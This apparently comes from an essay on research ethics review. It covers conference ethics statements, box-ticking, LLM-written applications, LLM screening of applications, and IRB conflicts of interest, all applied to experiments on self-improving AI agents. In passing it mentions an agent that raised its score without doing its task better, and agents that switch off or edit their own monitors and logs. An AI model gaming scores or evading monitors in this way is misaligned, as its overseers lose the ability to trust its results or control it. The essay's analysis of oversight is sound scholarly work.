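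Applicants also learn which wording gets approved. A doctoral student may borrow a colleague's approved application, keep the paragraph on risk because the committee had no questions about it, and lend the result to the next student, all without anyone being dishonest. The committee may have had no questions because the plan was safe or because the wording was too vague to question, and the students can't tell which. Applicants can thus get better at passing review without handling risk any better, much as Agent 114 raised its score without doing its task better.

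### USENIX Security's changing rule

The recent history of USENIX Security, one of the four leading security conferences, fits Babb's and Power's accounts rather well, although neither was writing about computing conferences. In its June 2024 call for papers, USENIX told authors that they "must consider the ethics of their work", even if they thought the subject did not apply to them. In the accompanying guidelines, it encouraged them to think critically and did not insist that they follow the guidelines exactly.

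In a later version of the call, USENIX told authors that they must "consider and discuss" the ethics, and its revised submission rules also required a separate section for this, just before the references. An author who had thought hard and written nothing could arguably have met the first wording but not the second. The organisers had a practical reason for the change, since they can check whether a paper has the section but not whether its author has considered the ethics.

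| Conference | What authors had to do about ethics |
|---|---|
| 2025, first wording | Consider it |
| 2025, later wording | Consider and discuss it, in a separate section |
| 2026 | Write an appendix with a fixed title and confirm three statements about it |
| 2027 | Nothing compulsory, though USENIX strongly encourages an appendix |

Many authors were unprepared for the requirement. Hantke and colleagues report that the 2025 conference rejected over 20% of papers in its first cycle, mainly because they had no ethics section. According to the organisers' figures, quoted in *An Analysis of the Peer Review Process in Security* (Doupé, 2025), the conference rejected 350 of 2,385 papers on administrative grounds over the year, 245 in the first cycle and 105 in the second. The organisers' figures cover every breach of the submission rules, so they don't show exactly how many papers failed over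 ethics.

The two accounts allow a rough comparison. If those 245 papers were more than 20% of the first cycle, that cycle had fewer than 1,225 papers, so the second had at least 1,160 and a rejection rate of at most 9%. The rate therefore fell by more than half within a year, probably because authors had learned to include the section. The fall is not evidence that they had started to think harder about ethics.

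For 2026, USENIX asked authors for an analysis of everyone the research could affect, or a justified alternative. Authors had to attest that they had read the guidelines, that they had considered the ethics and believed their research and next steps to be ethical, and that the paper had a clearly marked appendix. The organisers could check only the third attestation by looking at the paper. They could reject a paper without review for an inadequate statement, or just for giving the appendix the wrong name.

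The rule for 2027 is looser and makes the ethics appendix optional. USENIX expects established methods to need little ethical analysis and wants to save the effort for new or substantial risks. Reviewers still judge the ethics of every paper, and they can ask authors for more information or recommend rejection. Authors must still include an appendix on open science, which lists their code and data and explains how to get them. Unlike the ethics appendix, it can be verified, whether or not that is why the organisers kept it. Reviewers can open the files, and a separate committee later checks that they are available.

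### What researchers do with a compulsory section

Hantke and colleagues read 99 calls for papers from the four conferences, going back to 1998, and 37 review forms to trace how such rules developed. A keyword search also found ethics vocabulary in 22.3% of the papers accepted in 2024, not far from the 27% in which Sri Ramulu and colleagues found a discussion of ethics. Neither count distinguishes a careful discussion from a stock phrase.

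The interviews with 20 security researchers offer more direct evidence on box-ticking. More than half said that ethics sections helped them reflect on their research. One had thought more about ethics for the 2025 conference than for any other and now uses that thinking as a starting point for new papers. But two of the ten junior researchers had copied text from other papers or had a language model write the section. Another said they would not read educational material before writing one.

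The interviewees had agreed to a long conversation about ethics and presumably wanted to look conscientious, so copying is probably more common than two in ten, and reflection less common than the interviews suggest.

Several interviewees feared that strict enforcement would make box-ticking worse. A senior researcher compared it to complicated password rules, which led people to reuse passwords and choose weaker ones. A former conference chair said that almost everyone they had talked to hated the new requirement, mainly because of the automatic rejections. Researchers in areas such as cryptography often didn't know what to write, which is likely to produce vague paragraphs.

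Yet there is a strong argument for making everyone write something. One interviewee said that the papers with the worst ethical problems are often those whose authors don't realise that ethics applies. Researchers building a self-improving agent, with no human subjects or personal data, could easily make this mistake, and under the 2027 rule they are also the people least likely to write an appendix.

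Hantke and colleagues would keep the section compulsory, with clearly defined exceptions. Authors would first answer four short questions about who is affected, what the effects are, how the team has reduced them and why it decided to go ahead. Those with nothing to discuss could then certify that they were exempt. This would at least make every team consider the questions briefly, though "nobody is affected" would soon become one of the stock answers that reviewers accept.

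The interviewees clearly preferred written comments to numerical scores on reviewers' forms. They rated a box for written comments to the conference's committee 4.55 out of 5 for usefulness, and a numerical ethics score 2.55. Three opposed scores altogether because they thought scores make reviewers think less. These are the opinions of a small group, but they make sense, because a reviewer has to identify a concern before explaining it in writing.

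### The NeurIPS impact statements

Five years earlier, in 2020, the machine learning conference NeurIPS had required authors to include a section on the broader impact of their work, covering both good and bad consequences. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers.

About 10% of the papers in effect opted out, some with just the words "Not applicable". The median statement was 138 words long. The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3, and some of that paper's authors had worked mainly on the ethical analysis. Opting out was most common in theory (25%) and least common in work on the social aspects of machine learning (1%), which is partly reasonable because the organisers had said that very theoretical papers could opt out.

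Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read a random sample of 300 statements. Some consisted of the sentence "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence", which the organisers had supplied as an example. Others were wholly positive, or added a short warning at the end. One team described the benefits of its method and then noted that, like any reinforcement learning method, it could have military uses, a true warning, but one that applies equally to every other paper in the field.

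Neither study reports how many statements were generic. The closest evidence concerns theoretical papers. In 27 of the 300 statements (9%), authors indicated that theoretical work had no foreseeable, negative or ethical consequences. In another 30 (10%), authors called their work theoretical but still described possible consequences, such as better tools for keeping people's online activity private. So authors did not always treat theoretical work as a reason to skip discussing consequences, although the papers differ and some in the first group may have had none to report.

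Ashurst and colleagues cite a survey in which the vast majority of authors had spent less than two hours on their statements and just under half had spent less than one, though it had only about 50 respondents. Authors had little reason to do more, since NeurIPS set no standard of quality and had told them that it would not reject a paper solely because of its statement.

In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory section with a checklist. One question was whether authors had discussed any potential negative impacts on society, which they could do anywhere in the paper. The organisers said authors had wanted more guidance and flexibility. Ashurst and colleagues point out that, as a result, outsiders can no longer easily collect the statements and see how authors respond.

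Papers from 2026 still carry a checklist of this kind. *Tracing the Cascade* (2026), which tested ten language models as autonomous agents, answers "N/A" to the checklist's question about IRB approval. That answer would have been just as correct if the agents had had access to the whole internet.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) also answers "N/A", but gives a more revealing explanation. Two unpaid labmates had assessed the models' output, and the researchers had decided for themselves that this needed no formal review. They may well have been right. But under the checklist's guidelines, "N/A" means that a paper involves no research with human subjects, so a reader who saw only the box would not have known there was anything to decide.

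### Applications that a machine wrote

Language models have removed most of the effort of finding and adapting a paragraph to copy. *Ethical Controversy Over Researchers — and Soon, IRBs — Using AI Tools* (Kusterbeck, 2025) reports that IRBs are receiving study plans written at least partly by AI. Thomas Harter, the IRB chair at Emplify Health, said members had asked who wrote one plan and concluded that it was AI because the plan did not follow the institution's usual format.

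That clue will not last, since a researcher can give the model the template. Harter's board has since added questions about AI use to its application form, but these depend on honest answers, and nobody knows how many applicants use these tools. AI use is not a fault in itself, since a researcher who writes poor English may describe a good plan much more clearly with a model's help.

Harter identified a deeper problem that predates AI. The researcher doesn't worry much about mistakes because catching them is the board's job, while the board relies on the researcher to have designed a sound study. If a model drafts the plan, the researcher may rely on the model too, and nobody may have thought the study through.

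*Leveraging AI Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Trial Proposals in Dermatology* describes a small test of the quality of proposals drafted by language models. Human scorers gave full marks for accuracy and comprehensiveness to the one proposal written by a person, and it remained the standard for the rest. The models included ChatGPT-o1 and Llama 3.1, which are now well behind the best, so the gap between human and model drafts has probably narrowed. Better drafts would help honest applicants, but they would also make it harder to spot a team that had not thought about its experiment.

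### Letting a model screen the applications

*Chat-IRB?* (Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues, 2025) proposes that committees use language models too. Developers would train a model on a committee's past questions and decisions and connect it to the committee's current policies. Before the meeting, the model would look for missing documents, contradictions and possible ethical problems. People would still make the difficult judgments and the final decision.

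The proposal is partly a response to box-ticking. If a model finds the missing signatures, members can spend the meeting on the substance. A model with access to earlier cases could also identify similar studies that the committee had treated differently, which most committees cannot easily find out.

The tests so far are small. Porsdam Mann and colleagues describe one in which four general-purpose models each reviewed seven case studies. Every model found several ethical issues in every case, but the reviews also had important omissions. The researchers who ran the test recommended using models only alongside people.

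*Large Language Model–Assisted Review of Clinical Trial Informed Consent for Data Reuse* reports a narrower test, in which GPT-4.1 read consent forms to find out what they allowed researchers to do with patients' data later. Its average accuracy was between 79.6% and 81.6%, depending on how much text it received at a time. If a form had ten points to check and the errors were independent, a model with 81.6% accuracy would get all ten right for about 13% of forms (0.816¹⁰). A current model would probably do better. But finding a clause in a consent form is much easier than finding a danger that the applicant has not mentioned.

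In *EthicAlly*, Grohmann (2025) would rather give the model to applicants. EthicAlly is a prototype for researchers in the social sciences and humanities. A researcher pastes in a proposal, and within about a minute the system returns a report with a risk score from 1 to 5 and suggested changes. It is meant to flag issues a committee would probably raise. An applicant could use the report to improve the study or only its description, and the committee would see much the same application either way.

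Porsdam Mann and colleagues acknowledge that members may think less carefully if they believe a model has already done the hard part. Seah adds, in the interview with Kusterbeck, that IRB members may lack the training in ethics to question the model's output. Both worries are reasonable but untested. Seah said in late 2025 that IRBs were not yet using generative AI in their reviews, so there was no practice to study, and Porsdam Mann and colleagues want pilot studies.

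Training data would be another problem in reviewing self-improving agents. A model trained on a university's past decisions would learn that software projects without human subjects need no review, and would apply this rule to every new agent faster and more consistently than the committee did. Porsdam Mann and colleagues are probably right that models could make committees more consistent, but here that would mean consistently exempting these agents from review.

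### What forms are good for

Committees have a reason to keep their forms, because having to write makes some people think. In the survey that Ashurst and colleagues cite, 16% of respondents had asked somebody else for help with their NeurIPS statement, which they might not have done if nobody had required one. The Stanford review had a similar effect on at least one team.

A form can also help people who mean well but don't know where to start. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025), which explains the kind of analysis USENIX required for 2026, suggests that researchers may neglect ethics because they don't know what their work could lead to. A question on the form about who else the experiment could affect may lead them to consider this for the first time.

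The record is useful even when writing it was a chore. Outsiders can spot the inconsistent accounts of what the Darwin Gödel Machine was allowed to change only because both were published. If something goes wrong later, people can also ask who made a written promise and whether they kept it.

### Telling reflection from compliance

Most of the evidence on ethics statements concerns their text, such as its length and the words it contains. But a team can write a thoughtful statement and still run the experiment exactly as planned. To find out whether writing a statement makes people think, researchers would have to check whether the experiment changes as a result.

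A university or funder could run this trial with any projects that use AI agents. Every team would first submit its technical plan, including the agent's permissions. The organisers would then randomly assign teams to write nothing more, write a general ethics statement, or answer specific questions about what the agent can reach and change. A few weeks later, all teams would submit their final plans. Specialists who did not know which group each team was in would judge whether the safeguards had improved.

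If the general statement mostly produced compliance, the teams that wrote it would have longer documents but the same safeguards as the teams that wrote nothing. If 10% of teams improve their safeguards anyway and a good form raises this to 20%, the study would need about 200 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. There are far too few projects on self-improving agents for that, so the study would have to include projects on other agents. Conferences receive enough submissions for a study of this size, and *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports that ICML ran a randomised experiment on AI in peer review in 2026. But researchers have usually finished their work by the time they submit it to a conference.

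A cheaper study could measure how generic the statements are. Researchers would remove the titles and technical names from ten statements in the same field and ask a specialist to match each to its paper. If the specialist did little better than guessing, the statements would be generic enough to fit any of the ten papers. The 1,898 NeurIPS statements are already public, so researchers could begin immediately.

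USENIX has also created a natural experiment by making its appendix optional. Many authors should keep writing specific appendices if they learned to reflect when it was compulsory, but most will stop if they learned only to comply. The comparison would be suggestive at best, because some careful authors will also drop the appendix when they need the space.

### A complete application that reveals nothing

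Suppose a university team wants to use the university's shared computers for two weeks to run a coding agent that rewrites its own program. The committee has agreed to review the project, and the team fills in every box truthfully.

| Heading on the form | The team's answer | What could also be true |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | None. The agent works on public test problems. | Hundreds of people use the same computers. |
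| Containment | The agent runs in a sandbox with limited network access. | It can read a password that also opens the group's other projects. |
| Monitoring | The system records every change. | The agent can edit the record. |
| Supervision | A researcher will oversee the run. | A student looks at the scores each morning. |
| Unexpected events | The team will pause the run and assess the situation. | Nobody has decided what counts as unexpected. |
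| Publication | The code will be public, with a safety warning. | Anyone can restart the agent with a stronger model. |

The answers would pass a completeness check by an administrator or a model. They sound responsible, but a team with a dangerous plan would have written the same thing.

A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose one plan in ten has a serious flaw, and that 95% of sound plans and 90% of flawed ones contain the sentence about the sandbox. After reading that sentence, the committee should put the chance of a flaw at:

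(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 0.095

The chance fell only from 10% to 9.5%, so the committee has learned almost nothing. If every team has a language model write its safeguards section, the sentence will appear equally often in sound and flawed plans, and the committee will learn nothing from it.

Suppose the committee instead requires a test before the real run. The team must instruct the agent to switch off its own monitor, and must attach the result. If 90% of sound plans would pass this test but only 20% of flawed ones, a pass brings the chance of a flaw down to 2.4%. These percentages are invented, but an answer is informative because sound and flawed plans produce it at different rates. When members draft a question, they can consider what a team with an unsafe plan would write, and drop the question if a team with a safe plan would write the same thing.

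The team could also attach things that are hard to fake by accident, such as the actual list of files the agent can change or the name of the person who will read the log each day. USENIX already does something similar for open science by requiring authors to hand over their files as well as describe them. Attachments would make the form shorter, but somebody on the committee would have to be able to read them.

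## Evidence on capture and conflicts of interest

The people best able to judge a self-improving agent often work in the same department as the applicant, so a committee that recruits them for their expertise also introduces a conflict of interest.

Capture can happen in three ways. Individual members may have ties to the company that sponsors a study. The university may gain from the research its own committee reviews. Or the board may depend on fees from applicants, who can go to another board. Nearly all the evidence comes from American medicine.

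### Members with ties to companies

The best figures come from *Industry Relationships Among Academic Institutional Review Board Members* (Vogeli, Applebaum and colleagues, 2015), which compares surveys of IRB members at leading American medical schools and teaching hospitals in 2005 and 2014. The second survey went to members at the 115 most research-intensive institutions and repeated questions from the first.

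| | 2005 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Members with a relationship to industry | 37.2% | 32.1% |
| Members who thought a colleague had not properly disclosed one | 10.8% | 6.7% |
| Members who felt pressure from their institution or department to approve a study | 18.6% | 10.0% |
| Members with a conflict who said they always disclosed it | 54.9% | 80.0% |

The fall in the share of members with ties could be due to chance. Disclosure improved a good deal, although the 80% figure has a confidence interval of 65% to 89% and so probably rests on a few dozen people. Voting did not improve. *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, adds that a quarter of the members with conflicts in the later survey had voted on a study in which they had a conflict, which the Common Rule forbids.

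A tie to a company could bias a board member, but it doesn't show that any board made a different decision because of it. The company may have nothing to do with the study under review. A cardiologist who advises drug companies may also be the first to notice that a new drug resembles one that failed. Vogeli and colleagues found signs of bias against industry in how members presented studies to their boards.

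A single biased vote changes a majority decision only when the other votes are evenly split. Suppose seven members attend and one of them will approve anything a certain company sends. If each of the other six has an 80% chance of approving and they decide independently, they will split three to three about 8% of the time (20 × 0.8³ × 0.2³). The discussion before the vote is a bigger worry. If the member with ties to the company is also the only one who understands the technology, the other six may be voting on that person's description of it.

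Researchers could test whether board members' ties to a sponsor change decisions by sending boards the same plan under the names of two sponsors, only one of which has such ties. Nobody seems to have done this.

### Universities that gain from the research they review

Committee members with no shares and no consulting work can still want their university to do well. For *Members of the Same Club*, Klitzman (2011) interviewed 46 chairs, administrators and members from IRBs at 34 American institutions. One co-chair said "We are all part of the same club" and compared a meeting with a visiting researcher to a locker room. The co-chair wondered whether a regional board with no personal relationships would be stricter.

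Junior members have more to lose than senior ones when they criticize colleagues' research. On one board, a resident (a doctor still in training) reviewed studies by their own teachers and told them what was wrong. The board warned that the department might not like this and suggested that the resident step aside, but the resident carried on. A doctoral student on a committee reviewing AI agents could easily be in the same position, and might be the member who knows most about the agents.

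In the surveys, the share of members who felt pressure to approve a study fell by almost half, to one in ten. That is encouraging, but members may not notice pressure that everybody around them takes for granted, and the question doesn't show whether anyone gave in.

American rules deal with a board member's conflicts of interest but, as GAO points out, do not require boards to manage those of the organisation they belong to. Ten of the 11 boards GAO studied had some procedure for managing these conflicts anyway. Four of the five that belonged to an institution barred people who raise research money from sitting on the board. This is sensible, but experts told GAO that there is no evidence that such practices lead to more ethical decisions.

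People most often cite the case of Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer who died in a gene therapy experiment at the University of Pennsylvania in 1999. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, describes close ties between the university and the company that stood to benefit. The lead researcher had a large financial interest in the company and directed a research institute at the university. The university had waived parts of its conflict-of-interest policy, licensed discoveries exclusively to the company and relied on it for research funding. Most of the people overseeing the trial were the university's own faculty.

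The case is good evidence that a university can let conflicts of interest accumulate, but weaker evidence that they caused the approval. The motives for lenient review were present, but nobody can know whether the board would have approved the study without the money. Boards with no such ties have also approved studies they should have questioned.

### Boards that live on fees

Independent boards belong to no university or hospital and charge for each review. According to GAO, their share of American drug research rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021, although the pandemic may have inflated the later figure by disrupting work at universities. Two private-equity-backed companies, WCG and Advarra, accounted for about 92% of the independent boards' share. A board that rejects too many studies could lose customers, and most of the experts GAO interviewed worried that investors might put profit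 and speed ahead of participants.

*Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes how GAO tested how easily independent review boards would approve something they shouldn't. Investigators invented a company, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a device to help women heal after surgery. The device matched several of the regulator's own examples of products that pose a significant risk. The investigators sent three independent boards a deliberately vague plan for testing it on people.

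One of the three boards approved the plan by seven votes to none, after asking for a consent form that someone with a fifth-grade reading level could understand. It described the device in its minutes as "probably very safe". The investigators had falsely claimed that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already cleared the device, and the board did not check this in the FDA's public database. The other two boards rejected the plan. One asked for the results of the animal tests that the plan mentioned, but there were none. A member of the other called the plan the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". None of the three boards questioned the forged licence.

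The investigators had picked boards that asked for little initial paperwork, so one failure in three can't be taken as a failure rate for boards in general. In Applied Clinical Trials' *IRB Found Coasting Through*, Erica Heath, who ran a commercial review company, said they had tested the "low-hanging fruit of the industry". The test included no university boards, so it can't show that commercial ones are worse. The two boards that refused presumably needed customers too, so depending on fees does not by itself make a board lenient, and the third may simply have been careless.

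The investigators also advertised a fake review board, and the response is better evidence of what some applicants want. The advertisement used the words "Fast Approval!", though nobody involved had any medical expertise. A real company submitted a plan to add a clinic to a trial of invasive surgery, and five more companies asked about the service.

Between 2010 and 2021, the FDA found serious violations in 4% of its inspections of all research ethics boards and 7% of its inspections of independent boards. But the warning letters that followed most often concerned poor minutes and missing written procedures, so the difference may reflect record-keeping more than leniency. In *Should Society Allow Research Ethics Boards to Be Run As For-Profit Enterprises?*, one side replied to critics that no data linked a board's profit status to the quality of its reviews, while Trudo Lemmens and Carl Elliott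 argued that commercial boards have a fundamental conflict of interest. Both claims can be true, because a conflict of interest can exist even if no one has measured its effects.

University boards can think commercially too. Klitzman interviewed someone from an IRB at a research institution who said that faster reviews bring in more drug company research.

### Who pays for university AI research

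How much AI research appears to depend on companies varies with the measure. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that Big Tech (usually meaning the largest technology companies) funded 10% of the papers at top AI conferences between 2018 and 2022. The share fell slightly, from 11% in 2020 to 9% in 2022, and public and non-profit funders supported much more of the work. Poleg's *Share of AI Papers with Corporate Authors* also finds company authors on only a small minority of AI papers up to 2025.

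Counting people instead of papers gives a very different result. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) cites a 2020 study in which a large majority of the computer science professors examined had at some point worked for Big Tech or received its money. The two results are compatible, because a professor who once had a company grant may write dozens of papers without one. The count of people matters more for a committee, because it recruits professors.

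Author lists omit many of these ties. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), a study of research on language processing, counts a paper as industry work if at least one author lists a company affiliation. This method would miss the company ties of a professor who consults for a company but lists only a university. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* also criticises an article on AI regulation for not disclosing that five of its 17 authors had ties to companies.

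Academics also depend on companies for computing power. According to CITRIS's *Is Silicon Valley pricing academics out of AI research?*, universities can't afford enough of it to keep up, so academics must often work with technology companies. Nobody seems to have published current data on how much university AI research runs on company machines, or how many professors hold a second post at a company. The funding figures stop at 2022, before most of the recent growth in AI spending.

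University and company work can be hard to separate in research on self-improving agents. Of the eight people who wrote the AI Scientist paper, Lu and colleagues openly state that three are affiliated only with Sakana AI, two only with academic institutions and three with both. Four of the five people who wrote the Darwin Gödel Machine paper are among those eight, and three of the four list Sakana AI on that paper too. This overlap shows how small the field is, and doesn't suggest that anybody did anything wrong. If the University of British Columbia had wanted a local expert to judge the Darwin Gödel Machine, the obvious candidates would have been the applicants, their students and people who hoped to work with them.

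### Colleagues, rivals and independent amateurs

An expert from another university may not be neutral either. They may be racing to publish the same idea, which gives them a reason to ask for delays. Klitzman found that IRB members may want to compete with applicants as well as help them. Two experts who have never met may also depend on the same company's grants or computing credits, and so share an interest in keeping the field unrestricted.

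The committee could instead choose people with no stake in AI, but they would miss more flaws. Suppose a specialist from the applicant's department would notice a faulty sandbox 60% of the time, but out of loyalty would mention it only half of those times. The committee would then hear about the fault from the specialist 30% of the time. If an independent member with no technical training would notice the fault 5% of the time and always mention it, the specialist would still be six times as likely to alert the committee.

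These numbers are invented, and they make the specialist look slightly better than is warranted. If the specialist raises no objection, the other members are likely to conclude that the sandbox is safe, whereas they learn nothing from a layperson's silence. A specialist who keeps quiet can therefore make a committee more confident without giving it any more information. It is best to have such specialists answer specific questions in writing and let others make the decision.

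### Refusing harmless work

A university's interests can also make review too strict. Health policy researchers at one institution in Klitzman's study wanted to use employees' health records to find out whether lower-paid staff had the same access to care as better-paid staff. The university's president and administration stopped the research, citing fears about confidentiality. Klitzman's interviewee thought the university had a conflict of interest because the answer might have embarrassed it.

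University leaders, not the IRB, blocked that study, and confidentiality may have been a real concern. But a committee that answers to the same leaders can learn which studies those leaders would rather not see. Elephant in the Lab's *Corporate influence as the modern thought police of AI research* describes academics and administrators who fear that sensitive topics could cost them important income.

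Concern for a university's reputation could lead a committee to stop the wrong AI experiments. A small, well-contained study of how agents cheat could produce the headline that the university's AI had switched off its own monitor. A much larger project to make agents better at programming sounds harmless and might attract a company's money. The committee would be tempted to refuse the first and approve the second, although the second could easily be more dangerous. It might also be tempted to refuse a study of security flaws in a donor's product, which would put no outsiders at risk but would be awkward for the university.

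Mistakes of this kind are hard to find afterwards. Victims of a harmful experiment may complain, but when an experiment is cancelled, the only person left to complain is the researcher, who may need the committee's approval again next year. IFP reports that most of the researchers it interviewed would criticise their IRB only anonymously.

### Recusal, outside members and publication

The standard remedy is recusal, in which a member with a conflict steps aside. Nine of the boards in GAO's sample asked members about conflicts when they joined, but only six had a process for updating the answers. One board checked its doctors against Open Payments, a public register of what drug and device companies pay doctors. AI has no obvious equivalent, so a committee would depend on what members chose to disclose. Klitzman found that members often decide for themselves whether to step aside, and boards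 are unsure whether friendship or rivalry counts as a conflict.

When members recuse themselves, the committee loses their knowledge, which is hard to replace in a small field. If only three of seven members know about AI agents and all three have worked with the applicant, the other four must decide without them. A conflicted member may still answer the committee's questions, but this helps only if the others know what to ask, so the committee should write its technical questions before it knows who the applicants are. Recusal also doesn't remove the university's own interest, since every employee shares it.

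Outside members address that problem more directly. An American IRB must have an outside member, but GAO notes that it can vote without that member present. Some of the boards GAO studied require the outside member to attend. One outsider is still easy for a dozen colleagues to outvote, and a university that wants several will have to pay them. People who run networks or computer security at another university might be good candidates to review work on self-improving agents, because they understand sandboxes and passwords but don't compete for AI grants.

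Committees could also publish their decisions, the reasons for them, and which members stepped aside. Outsiders could then see whether a committee approved everything from a celebrated laboratory and questioned everyone else. Publication is one of the few remedies for both kinds of capture, because it would also expose unjustified refusals. But a published plan could give a rival an idea or show an attacker a weakness, and members might speak less freely. Publishing after the experiment ends would avoid most of the first two problems, though by then it would be too late to reverse a bad decision.

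### Letting researchers choose a board

IFP would let any researcher with federal funding choose a qualified outside board instead of their university's own, and the university would have to accept that board's decision. The grant would list the cost of review as a separate item so that researchers could compare prices.

IFP argues that a board outside the university is freer to resist a powerful professor, and that a board which reviews hundreds of similar studies gets better at reviewing them. An outside board would probably also be faster. IFP describes a study of stored biological samples that took two and a half years to get through a university's process. An independent board told IFP that the study would almost certainly have been exempt from full review, at a cost of $1,105 and a wait of about a week. IFP picked the example to support its case, but even a much shorter delay would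 be hard to justify for such a study.

One objection to letting researchers choose among boards is that they would shop for approval. In GAO's undercover test, one of three boards approved the study, so an applicant assigned to a board at random would have had a one in three chance of approval, while an applicant who could try all three would have been certain of it. One of Klitzman's interviewees had heard colleagues say that private IRBs would accept a study design that a university's board would not.

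IFP replies that careless review is a losing strategy because a board that fails an inspection may have to close. The board that approved the imaginary device did eventually close, but only after undercover investigators caught it, and ordinary inspections are rare. The federal Office for Human Research Protections completed 88 in the 12 years to 2021. At that rate, it would need more than two centuries to visit every organisation it oversees. The FDA inspects many more boards and now plans to visit each independent one at least every five years, according to GAO's record of follow-up to its report. That record, with news up to December 2025, lists three of GAO's four recommendations as still open.

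IFP therefore wants more spot checks and would let agencies require accreditation. Yet some of GAO's experts complained that accreditors look at policies and paperwork and do not audit a board's decisions. IFP also rejects tighter federal supervision of university boards, arguing that the government lacks the capacity, but relies on more supervision to keep the boards in its own scheme honest. It can fairly answer that a few large boards are easier to supervise than thousands of small ones. But researchers won't have much choice if two companies do nearly all the independent reviewing.

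Letting researchers choose their review board would be riskier for self-improving agents than for drug trials. No accreditation scheme or inspector covers this kind of review, and a laboratory can usually avoid review altogether. The people at risk are also outsiders with no say in which board the laboratory picks. A university that wanted the advantages of specialist boards could let researchers choose one but require every plan to list any earlier refusals. A second board could still disagree with the first, but it would have to explain why.
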